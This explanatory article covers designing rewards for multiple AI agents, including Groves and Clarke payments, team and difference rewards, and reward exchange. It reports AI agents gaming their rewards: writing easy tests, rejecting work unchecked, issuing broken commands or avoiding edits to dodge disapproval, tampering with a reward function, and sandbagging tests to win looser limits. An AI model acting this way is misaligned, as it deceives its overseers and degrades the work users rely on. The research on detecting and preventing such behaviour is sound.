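# Tying AI agents' rewards to other agents' outcomes and to human approval

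## What it means to tie an agent's reward to others

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives each of an AI system's attempts a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the system's own result, such as whether its program runs. It can also depend on how well another AI system does, what that system does or reports, or whether a person approves. Economists have long studied such arrangements among people and firms, calling the field mechanism design, and AI researchers now apply the same tools to language models.

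A coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software, might have a reward with three parts. It earns one part when its program passes tests the agent wrote, another when a second model reviews and accepts the program, and the last when the user approves the change. Each part gives the agent a reason to do something other than write good code, even though each looks like a measure of good code.

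When one model writes both a program and the tests that determine its reward, it can score well by writing easy tests. According to *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), this happens when the model can see the program while it writes the tests. Hiding the program prevents this, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to that program. *Code-A1* instead trains two models, rewarding one for the tests its code passes and the other for the defects its tests expose.

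How informative a reviewer's verdict is depends on how the reviewer is rewarded. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 85% of the programs a reviewing agent saw in training were faulty, so a reviewer scored only on its verdicts could do well by rejecting nearly every program without running any. In a trial with that reward, the training score rose while accuracy on held-out programs stayed between 56% and 58%. A coding agent facing that reviewer would have had little reason to be careful, because the reviewer would have rejected most of its work either way. The revised reward gives 0.05 for a correct rejection and another 0.75 for an input that breaks the program.

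An agent rewarded for the user's approval can protect its score by avoiding situations in which the user might disapprove. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two instances in Composer, a coding agent that the software company Cursor trains on users' responses. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward.

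### The basic terms

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, is a simpler product that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Tab is an *agent* because it chooses between actions, in this case showing the programmer a suggestion or showing nothing. The *reward* is the number that follows the choice. In an example from *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The *designer* is the person or organisation that sets the rewards and wants a certain outcome. Here the designer is Cursor, which wants a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that say who reports or does what, and which reward follows. Under Tab's rules, the model shows or withholds a suggestion, the user accepts or rejects any suggestion shown,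 and Tab receives the matching reward.

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%, so an agent that maximises its reward does what Cursor wants. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting and following instructions are each agent's best choice. Tab makes no reports, so only the condition about following instructions applies to it. If Tab also had to state p, and Cursor added a bonus for high stated values, Tab could increase its reward by exaggerating, and the mechanism would no longer be incentive compatible.

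Economists care about this property because of a result called the revelation principle. *Mechanism design theory*, the Nobel Prize organisation's introduction to the field, explains that to find out what mechanisms can achieve, it is enough to study those in which telling the truth is optimal. This is enough because, if someone would gain by lying under one set of rules, the designer can write new rules that respond to the truth just as the old ones responded to the lie.

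A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose a coder and a reviewer each earn a reward of 1 whenever the reviewer agrees with the coder's claim that the program works. If the coder always makes this claim and the reviewer always agrees, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium even if the program is broken.

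An agent can treat other agents as part of its surroundings while their behaviour stays fixed, but not while they are learning too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, sets out this condition. When rewards are linked, so that what one agent receives depends on another agent's outcome, action or report, the agents are usually learning at the same time.

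### Training reward and acquired preference

The discussion so far has treated an agent as something that acts to raise its reward. Whether a trained language model fits that description is disputed. Reward changes the model's internal parameters during training. When the model later works for a customer, it may receive no reward and act only on the dispositions it acquired in training.

The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people confuse an agent's reward with its goal. He says that rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to notice rubbish and go to it, but this does not in itself give the robot the goal of obtaining reward. Models do engage in reward hacking, meaning that they earn high reward in ways the designer did not want. TurnTrout doesn't think this refutes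 his argument, because nearly all the observed cases are of one type, such as writing the expected test answers straight into a program. He says tampering with the reward itself is rare, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. He does think reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The writer gwern disagrees more fundamentally. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

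In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm, and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. They gave the same reward training to the original model, which had not been taught the constitution. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 their rate was about the same as the original's. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning beforehand included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

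Some of the earlier teaching still survived. After a different round of training, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with the constitution cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those in training. A designer therefore cannot infer a model's preferences from the last reward it received, or count on values taught earlier to withstand a reward that opposes them.

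*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) gives the fullest formal treatment of rewards for AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. It shows which behaviour a designer can bring about in one or more agents when every agent must find it best both to report honestly and to follow instructions.

Bergemann and colleagues offer two main readings of "AI preferences". The literal reading is that a model's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. The other treats the phrase as shorthand for consistent behaviour. If a model's choices are stable enough, an observer can describe them as if the model were maximising something, without claiming that anything inside it resembles wanting. To support the second reading, they cite work from 2025 in which larger models were less likely to make contradictory choices, though they grant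 that measured preferences can change with the prompt.

The second reading assumes less, and it is enough for most of the theory. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly weak definition of "incentive", under which an agent has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model ever reasons about reward. "Reason to do" something can be understood in the same way.

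### An agent with a bias

Suppose the right action is a number θ (theta), which the agent knows and the designer does not. The agent chooses an action a, and the designer loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent's own payoff is −(a − θ − b)², which is highest at a = θ + b. The number b is the agent's *bias*, the gap between the action it prefers and the action the designer wants. If the agent maximizes only its own payoff, it picks θ + b and the designer loses b².

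Let θ be the number of files a software repair should change, and let b = 1. If the right number is 5, the agent changes 6, and the designer loses (6 − 5)² = 1. On the "consistent behaviour" reading, b = 1 means only that this agent reliably changes one file too many.

A designer who knows the bias can remove it with a reward of −2ba, which for b = 1 is a charge of 2 per file. Changing 6 files now gives the agent 0 − 12 = −12, changing 5 gives −1 − 10 = −11, and changing 4 gives −4 − 8 = −12. Five is best. This is no accident of the numbers, because

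−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − 2bθ − b²,

and the last two terms do not depend on a. With the charge in place the agent ranks actions exactly as the designer does. The designer never had to learn θ, only b.

The difficulty arises when the designer doesn't know the bias b. Suppose it is 0 or 2 with equal chance. Without any reward, the designer loses 0 or 4, an average of 2. A charge of 2 per file, which is right for the average bias of 1, leaves the biased agent one file too high and pushes the unbiased agent one file too low, for a loss of 1 either way. This halves the average loss, but the unbiased agent now makes mistakes. In general, the loss without any reward is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, and a single charge of this kind can remove only the first term.

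To do better, the designer needs information about the particular agent, which other agents may have or reveal. The difference between two agents' actions may reveal their biases. The designer can also check their answers against each other, which is the idea behind peer prediction. An overseer may also be able to observe the bias and correct it, though the overseer can be biased too.

### Why reward is not pay

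A training reward is a number in a program, so raising it takes no money from the designer, whereas an employer has to pay for a larger bonus. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, rewards therefore do not enter the designer's losses and have no upper or lower limit. A reward of minus infinity amounts to a prohibition, so a permission is an extreme kind of reward schedule that assigns 0 to the allowed actions and minus infinity to the rest.

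A designer can base a reward only on what someone can observe. If the designer can measure neither the action nor the circumstances, no reward schedule helps, however large the rewards.

Some common training methods, including the one Wang and colleagues use, rescale rewards within each group of attempts, so multiplying every reward by a thousand would change nothing. Only the size of each part of the reward relative to the others matters. In theory, a reward can be made large enough to outweigh an agent's own preference, but this may not carry over directly to these methods.

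Supervision also takes effort, even when handing out rewards does not. Agarwal and colleagues separate the rewards used in training from a table of what the outcomes are worth to the human. In a small demonstration, they value a correct answer at 1.0 if the auditor, a second agent that checks the work, lets it through, and at −0.3 if the auditor wrongly flags it, because somebody must then resolve the false alarm.

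Rewarding an AI agent also differs from paying people because a firm can usually assume that its staff want money, whereas the designer of an AI system knows neither what the agent wants nor everything it can do. A model cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability, but it can fail one on purpose, a practice known as sandbagging, so a low score doesn't prove that it is weak. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. An incentive-compatible mechanism has to deter an agent from sandbagging during testing, from disobeying once it is in use, and from combining the two.

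The value of testing depends on how bias varies with ability. In one of the paper's examples, θ lies between 0 and 1, and the designer sets a cap on the agent's action. For an agent with known bias b that can reach the cap, the ideal cap is 1 − b. Suppose the stronger of two models has bias 0.25 and the weaker has bias 0.1. The designer would like to cap the strong model at 0.75 and the weak one at 0.9, but the strong model can then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. When bias rises with ability in this way, testing is no better for the designer than setting one common cap. When stronger models are less biased, the ideal caps rise with ability, so no model gains by pretending to be weaker, and the designer does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

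### Forms of dependence

Some coding systems are already trained with linked rewards. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), one agent plans and another writes the program, and the planner's reward depends on the accuracy of the resulting programs. *MAS-OPD* (2026) compares two ways to reward a coder and a tester. Under a team reward, each agent's reward is the share of tests that the submitted program passes. Under separate rewards, the tester's score depends on whether its own test agrees with a reference solution, so the tester isn't rewarded for the coder's work.

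The table sets these schemes beside the other forms of dependence, with one way in which an agent might exploit each.

| The reward depends on | Example | A way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent's outcome | A planner's reward follows the accuracy of the coder's program (*CoRe-Code*) | Collect reward for the other agent's work |
| Another agent's action | Two agents' rewards vary with the difference between their actions (Bergemann and colleagues) | Settle on the same wrong action |
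| Another agent's report | An answer scores well if it helps to predict other agents' answers | Give answers that agree but are false |
| Another agent's errors | An auditor earns reward for catching a wrong program (Agarwal and colleagues) | Flag work without checking it |
| Human approval, as a reward | An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 (Jackson and colleagues) | Avoid occasions for disapproval |
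| Human approval, as a permission | A test result decides which actions the agent may take (Bergemann and colleagues) | Hide ability to obtain looser limits |

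## Rewarding an agent for how other agents fare

Suppose three AI agents share a server, and an overnight job would rebuild the file index they all use. The rebuild is worth +5 to agent A, which searches the index constantly. It would slow the other two agents' work, so it is worth −2 to agent B and −1 to agent C. The total is +2, so the designer would want the job to run, but each agent knows only its own value and the designer knows none of them. If the designer asks the agents for their values and adds them up, B can stop the job by reporting −10.

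Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found rewards that remove an agent's reason to lie. He studied a conglomerate whose head makes decisions that affect every division, based on what their managers report. A manager who cares about his own division's profit may send false figures to influence the head's decision.

### Groves and Clarke payments

Under Groves's rule, the designer picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each agent then receives a reward equal to the total value the other agents reported for that option, in addition to its own value. If the job runs, B loses 2 but receives a reward of 5 − 1 = 4, so it ends with 2. If B stops the job by lying, it ends with 0.

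In general, let v be an agent's true value for an option and R the sum of what the others report for it, so the agent ends up with v + R. The designer picks the option with the highest sum of the agent's report and R. If the agent reports v truthfully, the designer maximises what the agent ends up with, and a lie can only change the choice to an option that leaves the agent with the same or less. This holds whatever the other agents report, even if they are lying, so truthful reporting is a *dominant* strategy, which is more than a Nash equilibrium requires.

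The rule is expensive if the rewards are money. In the example they are −3, +4 and +3, so the designer pays out 4 for a job worth 2. The economist Edward Clarke proposed a version that hands out nothing here and charges each agent for the harm its presence does to the others:

charge = (the others' best total if the agent were absent) − (the others' total under the option chosen)

Without A, the job would be worth −3 in total to B and C, so it would not run and they would get 0. With A, it runs and they get −3, so A pays 3 and keeps 2. Without B, the job would still run, because 5 − 1 is positive, so B changes nothing and pays nothing. C also pays nothing, for the same reason.

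| Agent | Value of the job | Groves reward | Ends with | Clarke charge | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | −2 | +4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | −1 | +3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each agent still does best by reporting honestly, because it ends up with the welfare of the whole group minus a number that its own report cannot affect (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019, *Game Theory*). B could stop the job by claiming a loss above 4, but it would then pay 4 to avoid a loss of 2. If the job were worth only 2.5 to A, A could make it run by claiming 5, but it would then pay 3.

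*Incentive-based Decentralization* gives the principle behind both rules, which is to charge each person what his choice costs everyone else, or pay him what they gain from it. In the lecture slides *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call an agent pivotal if the outcome would differ without that agent, and only pivotal agents pay or receive anything.

Clarke's rule leaves B and C worse off than if nobody had proposed the job. The designer can't pass A's charge of 3 on to them in proportion to their stated losses, because they would then overstate those losses. Among people, the money has to go somewhere else, but an AI agent's charge is only subtracted from its reward, so nobody has to receive it. The rule guarantees that an agent can't gain by lying alone, but agents can still gain by agreeing to misreport together.

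### Team reward and free riding

Groves's rule depends on agents stating their values, but a team reward does not, because it gives every agent the group's measured result, as a total or an average.

Groves discusses the human version, a salary plus a share of profits, and compares it with a "paid worker" scheme in which an employee earns a wage for the right decision and nothing otherwise. The second scheme separates good decisions from bad ones, but the head of the organization must already know what the right decision was. Profit sharing requires only the profit figure, but one employee's mistake lowers everybody's pay, and nobody can tell from the pay who made it.

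If effort is costly, profit sharing also invites *free riding*, in which an agent leaves the work to others and still collects its share. Suppose two agents each choose an effort a, which adds a to the team's output and costs the agent a²/2. The surplus is largest when each chooses an effort of 1, which gives an output of 2, a total cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each agent gains only half of each unit it adds, so it chooses an effort of ½. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to ¾. With n agents, each chooses 1/n, so ten agents together still produce only 1, while the surplus would be largest at an output of 10. An AI agent has a cost of effort if its reward includes a penalty for time or for long answers.

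Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that if the designer sees only total output, and the payments always add up to exactly that output, then no payment rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium for two or more agents. This applies to equal shares and also to rules that use bonuses or fines.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, sketched here. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs an agent exactly what it adds to output. An agent that slacks enough to lower output by a small amount ε therefore saves about ε in effort costs, and the rule must cut its pay by at least that much to deter it. Nobody can see who slacked, so the rule must cut all n agents' pay by that much, or about nε in total. But output has fallen by only ε, and payments that add up to output can fall by no more than that.

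This problem can be avoided if the payments don't have to add up to the team's output. In the example, the rule could pay each agent 0.75 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. If the other agent works, an agent is left with 0.25 by working and 0 or less by slacking. When the team misses the target, none of its members gets the output. Holmstrom thought an owner outside the team should run such a scheme, and saw this as an advantage of firms with such owners over partnerships. However, the target creates a second equilibrium, in which both agents do nothing because neither can profitably reach 2 alone.

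A designer of AI agents has the simpler option of rewarding every agent with the whole output instead of a share of it, because training rewards don't have to come out of that output. Each agent then gains 1 for every unit it adds and chooses an effort of 1 whatever the other does. The rewards now add up to twice the output, which would ruin a partnership but is harmless here. Groves notes in a footnote that if the payments are merely "success indicators", they need not add up to any fixed part of the payoff. Training methods that rescale rewards do not undo this, because the output still counts for more, relative to the penalty for effort, than it would if each agent received only a share.

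Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that breaking the budget does not generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk. The theorem itself assumes that the designer measures output as a single number. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a rule that divides the output exactly and still gives efficient effort generally exists if the number of separate measures exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by one less than the number of agents. With one effort choice each, ten agents would need two measures and two agents would need three.

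A shared team reward does not show the designer which agents contributed. If ten agents' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, any one agent accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the team reward. Training strengthens whatever an agent did when the team happened to do well, including actions that did not help. Groves notes that economic theory generally assumes a producer will leap at an extra penny, but a learning algorithm can respond to a small gain in reward only if it can detect that gain among the variation caused by other agents.

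Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, in which a planning agent directs a reasoning agent through mathematics problems. ReMA gives every turn by either agent the same reward, based on the final answer. To measure a turn's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less and often left its turn blank or copied the planner. Accuracy on the 500 MATH500 problems went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so the shift in work between the agents is clearer than any harm to accuracy.

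This differs from the free riding that economists describe, since ReMA's reward does not penalize effort. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to the training formula, which divides the credit for an attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Attempts with blank or copied turns tend to be short, so the formula favors them. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Their full remedy, which also rewards turns for their influence on later ones, reached 78.4%.

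### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A more direct remedy is to ask what the team would have achieved without the agent. Let G be the team's result. The *difference reward* for agent i, an idea that goes back to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer around 2001, is

G(all) − G(all with agent i replaced by a default),

where the default might be silence or some standard action. Suppose a team of coding agents passes 80 of 100 tests. Without its documentation agent it would pass 78, and without its debugging agent 30. A team reward gives both agents 80, while the difference rewards are 2 and 50.

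The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises the difference reward raises G by the same amount. The agent therefore has the same incentives as under a team reward. The subtraction also removes much of the noise, because the effects of the other agents' luck appear in both terms and largely cancel.

Clarke's charges produce the same kind of reward. In the index example, the group's total is 2 with A and 0 without it, a difference of 2, which is what A keeps. The difference is 2 − 4 = −2 for B and 2 − 3 = −1 for C, which also matches what Clarke's rule leaves them. The default here is that the agent is absent and the designer decides again.

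Difference rewards do not handle duplicated work well. If two agents write the same correct patch, each earns 0, because the team would have passed with only the other's patch. If both then stop writing it, the team has no patch, and the reward for writing it rises again.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on pairs of language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets when it answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver's credit is a blend of the two scores.

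On MATH500, the difference reward beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models that Li and colleagues tested with their main training method. Other tests gave mixed results. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, one model improved from 25% to 35%, while another fell from 57.5% to 45%, a drop of five problems. With a second training method, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The comparison also somewhat favours the difference reward, because that reward needs extra runs to measure what the Solver does alone. Li and colleagues conclude that crediting each role separately is useful, but they don't say it is always better.

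The choice of default may explain some of the unevenness. When a designer deletes a planner's message, the coder downstream receives an input with no plan, which may never happen in normal use. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that deletion measures the value of having the agent present at all, and that extra runs do not remove the resulting error. The error is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it does not change their ranking, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

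The paper's own method, C3, rewinds a run to just before a message, replaces the message with alternatives that the same agent could have written, and lets the rest of the team continue to the end from each one. With four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking that used sixteen. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical maximum. A separate model trained to predict the value of messages had a correlation of 0.29. When used to train a two-agent team, C3 beat MAGRPO, which gives every decision in a run the same score, by 8.28 points on MATH500.

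C3 needs a complete record of everything that later agents read. If an agent has sent an email or changed an outside database, text alone can't restore the earlier state, and the guarantee fails. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method it covers that estimates credit for individual messages this way, and notes that the computation required grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

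### Reward exchange

A team reward makes each agent weigh every other agent as heavily as itself. Often a weaker link is enough. Under *reward exchange*, an agent keeps a share s of its own reward and the rest goes to the other n − 1 agents in equal parts. If agent i earns rᵢ, it ends up with

s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward. At s = 1, the agents are independent. At s = 1/n, each of the n agents receives the group's average reward, which is a team reward. The designer wants the largest s at which each agent still does better by cooperating.

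Take a public-goods game in which each of n agents has 1 unit and may put it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by m, which lies between 1 and n, and splits it equally. Contributing changes an agent's own reward by m/n − 1, a loss, and raises every other agent's reward by m/n. After the exchange, the agent's net gain from contributing is

s(m/n − 1) + (1 − s)(m/n) = m/n − s.

It contributes if s is below m/n. With four agents and a multiplier of 2, each can keep almost half of its reward.

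The prisoner's dilemma works in a similar way. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives 3 after the exchange and defecting gives 5s, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. An agent that cannot predict its partner therefore needs s to be below 0.6 to be sure that cooperating is better. Between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent prefers to do the opposite of the other. At 0.7, the agents settle on one cooperating and the other defecting, for a total of 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated.

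Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proved that exchanging rewards can always make cooperation each agent's best choice in games where switching from defecting to cooperating raises the group's total reward, whatever the others do. This works when each of the n agents keeps 1/n of its own reward, because each then receives a fixed fraction of the total. The largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains their best choice, which they call the self-interest level, therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

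How far this share exceeds 1/n depends on which agents affect each other. In one family of games, defecting gains an agent 1, while cooperating gives the other agents a total of 3, split equally. Two agents can then keep 3/4 of their own rewards, three can keep 3/5, and ten can keep only 1/4, because each agent receives a smaller part of the benefit from each other agent's cooperation. If each agent's cooperation instead helps a single neighbour, and agents can direct their transfers to the neighbour who helps them, they can keep 3/4 however large the group is. A designer who knows which agents depend on each other can therefore let them keep more of their own rewards.

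Willis and colleagues list as conditions that agents value reward in a common currency and that they can bind themselves to the exchange. Both are hard to meet among independent parties, but when one designer trains all the agents, the designer sets the units and imposes the exchange. The third condition, that agents act rationally on their rewards, is less certain for language models.

In more complicated environments, nobody can work out the limit by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues estimated it in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) by training small neural networks in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds. They first trained each agent on its own reward alone, then lowered s in steps until the group did as well as it did at any setting.

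In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow only if some remain nearby. Agents trained only on their own rewards stripped the trees. The group's total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, with no significant change below that, so the limit lies between those two values. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some of the seven agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. The estimated limit there is between 0.25 and 0.29. A team reward for seven agents corresponds to s = 0.14, so in both worlds an agent could keep roughly twice as much of its own reward as it would under a team reward.

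These estimates are rough. Each comes from five training runs per setting, and the one for Clean Up depends on a lenient statistical cutoff of 0.1. With the more usual 0.05, it would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33. Behaviour clearly changed, though. One agent in Clean Up cleaned full-time, picking no apples and relying on its share of the reward from those the others picked. This matters for shutdown because such an agent also loses reward if somebody switches the other agents off.

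When Willis and colleagues retrained agents that had never met a selfish group, agents trained at the estimated limit did slightly better than those given a full team reward. They suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily learn which of its actions led to reward. If so, partial exchange eases the credit problem as well as reducing free riding.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest test of shared reward for language models. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins over several rounds. In each round, each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands decide which agent values a coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. The group does best if both are honest about their hands and the coins go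 to whoever values them more.

Agents trained only on their own rewards told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. They averaged 27.5 each, the same as an even split of every pile would produce. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9, almost the maximum of 50, but a selfish agent could exploit them. When the two kinds of agent were paired, the selfish one scored 50.6 and the other scored 17.5.

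Piche and colleagues got a better balance with Advantage Alignment, which changes how training uses the rewards. It strengthens actions that help the other agent when things have recently gone well for the learner, and weakens them when things have gone badly. The resulting agents lost only narrowly to selfish ones, 26.2 to 30.0. In exchange for that protection, they averaged 41.6 with each other, about a sixth less than fully cooperative pairs earn. The method is also less dependable, with two of eight training runs ending in greedy play. A designer who controls every agent in a closed system has little need for it, but one whose agents will deal with other companies' agents probably needs it.

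### When concern for others does harm

The guarantee for reward exchange holds only if cooperating always raises the group's total. Otherwise, linking rewards can make things worse. Suppose two agents each have a nearby server. An agent's delay is 2 if it uses a server alone and 4 if both agents share it, plus 3 for distance if it uses the other agent's server. If both use their own, each has a delay of 2.

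Now suppose each agent starts on the other's server and waits 5. A selfish agent moves to its own server, because it waits only 4 there even while sharing with the other agent. The other agent now waits 7, so it also moves to its own server, and both wait 2. Under a team reward neither agent moves, because the first move would cut one agent's delay by 1 and add 2 to the other's, raising the total from 10 to 11. The agents stay at a total of 10 when they could reach 4. Partial concern for the other agent can be enough to keep them there. With reward exchange, the first agent stays put if it retains less than 2/3 of its own reward. A difference reward does not help either, because it rises and falls with the team's total.

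*The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis et al., 2010) studies congestion games, in which a road or machine gets slower as more agents use it. It finds that even partial concern for others can make the worst equilibrium worse. In a simpler class of these games, where all agents can use the same machines on equal terms, the right balance of selfishness and concern for others leads to the best outcome.

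The damage is limited because the good outcome remains an equilibrium under the team reward, so only agents that start in the wrong place get stuck. Agents also try random actions during training, and both may happen to move at the same time. Still, a designer cannot assume that more sharing is safer. Willis and colleagues saw a mild case in Externality Mushrooms, a third Melting Pot world, where performance fell slightly as agents kept less of their own reward. When they tested mixtures of cooperative and selfish agents there, the group did best with one selfish member.

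Groves payments have a related weakness if agents already care about each other. Suppose A, in the index example, counts every unit of loss to B or C as a loss of its own. The job was worth 5 to A, but Groves's rule subtracts the others' loss of 3 from A's reward and A's own concern subtracts another 3, leaving −1. A will understate its value to stop the job, even though the job is good for the group. In general, if A gives the others' losses a weight of w, the job is worth 5 − 3(1 + w) to A, which is negative when w exceeds 2/3.

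A designer who knows w can fix this by scaling the Groves reward down to 1 − w of the others' value, so that everyone's value is counted once between the reward and the agent's own concern for others. But w is part of an agent's bias, and the designer may not know it. Language models differ a good deal in how much they weigh others' outcomes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played public-goods games in which everyone received an equal share whatever they had put in. Conventional models kept cooperating, while models trained to reason at length cooperated less over time or erratically.

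Training can also shift this concern for other agents without linking their rewards. In *Social Priors* (2026), five agents harvest from one lake for up to twelve months, and the run ends early if they exhaust it. Groups of the original model, Qwen3-32B, kept the lake going. When a version trained to be antisocial replaced one member, it took 23.3 tons in the first month, while a prosocial replacement took 10, the same as its peers. Yet all-prosocial groups reached the twelfth month in only 6 of 15 runs, so prosocial training did not guarantee that a group would manage the lake well. A designer would have to measure such dispositions before deciding how large a Groves reward should be, and measure them again after further training.

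Every scheme in this section also needs a figure for how each agent fared, and some agents may be able to inflate theirs. Under reward exchange based on self-reports, an agent that claims an extra point keeps part of it and passes the rest to the other agents, who have no reason to object. Groves's rule resists this better, because an agent's own statement affects its reward only by changing the decision. But once the decision is final, the agent also has no incentive to report its results accurately.

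The designer can use measured results, such as tests the agents did not write, wherever they exist. If the agents' opinions must also be used, the designer can limit how much they count. Li and colleagues tried this in a second method, SEPO, in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. A checker first gives the pair +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings then move each agent's reward by at most 0.2. A higher rating raises an agent's reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

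Overrating itself therefore raises an agent's reward if the team is right and lowers it if the team is wrong. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent that always overrates itself comes out ahead if the team is right more than half the time. But overrating cannot give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one, because the ratings have too little weight. In the reported tests, SEPO did about as well as a plain shared reward. On MATH500, SEPO scored 59.2% and the shared reward 57.8% with one model, and both scored 87.0% with another.

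## Rewarding two agents by the difference between their actions

A designer can cancel an agent's bias with a fixed charge if they know the bias, but otherwise they can remove only its average that way. Bergemann and colleagues propose getting the missing information from a second agent that does the same task. Each agent's reward depends on the gap between their actions, and the designer never has to observe the right action or either agent's bias.

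Their model extends the earlier squared-loss example to two agents with biases b₁ and b₂, both of which see the right action θ. The designer's loss is now the sum of the two squared errors. The designer does know the relation b₂ = f(b₁), where f is a continuous, strictly decreasing function with f(0) = 0. So if one agent is biased upwards, the other is biased downwards, and the two biases grow in size together. The rewards depend on D = a₂ − a₁, the difference between the two actions.

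### Equal and opposite biases

Suppose two agents each reserve memory for a copy of the same job, which needs θ gigabytes. One reserves too much and the other too little by the same amount, so b₂ = −b₁, but the designer knows neither the amount nor which agent is which. In this case the scheme gives both agents the same reward,

−(1/η − 1) D²/2,

where η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. A smaller η makes the penalty steeper. At η = 0.1 it is 4.5D².

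Let the biases be +1 and −1. Without the penalty, the agents reserve θ + 1 and θ − 1, for a loss of 2. With the penalty, they reserve θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1. At θ + 0.1, agent 1 is 0.9 below the amount it prefers, so going lower would reduce its reward before the penalty by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per gigabyte. The gap between the agents is 0.2, so going lower would also reduce the penalty by 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 per gigabyte. These effects cancel, and the same holds for agent 2 in the opposite direction. The loss is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

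At η = 0.01 the loss would be 0.0002. But steeper penalties can slow learning, because each agent then follows the other more closely than it follows θ. If both start at θ + 1 and repeatedly choose the best reply to the other's last action, their average error takes three or four rounds to halve at η = 0.1 and about 35 at η = 0.01.

### Why the scheme works

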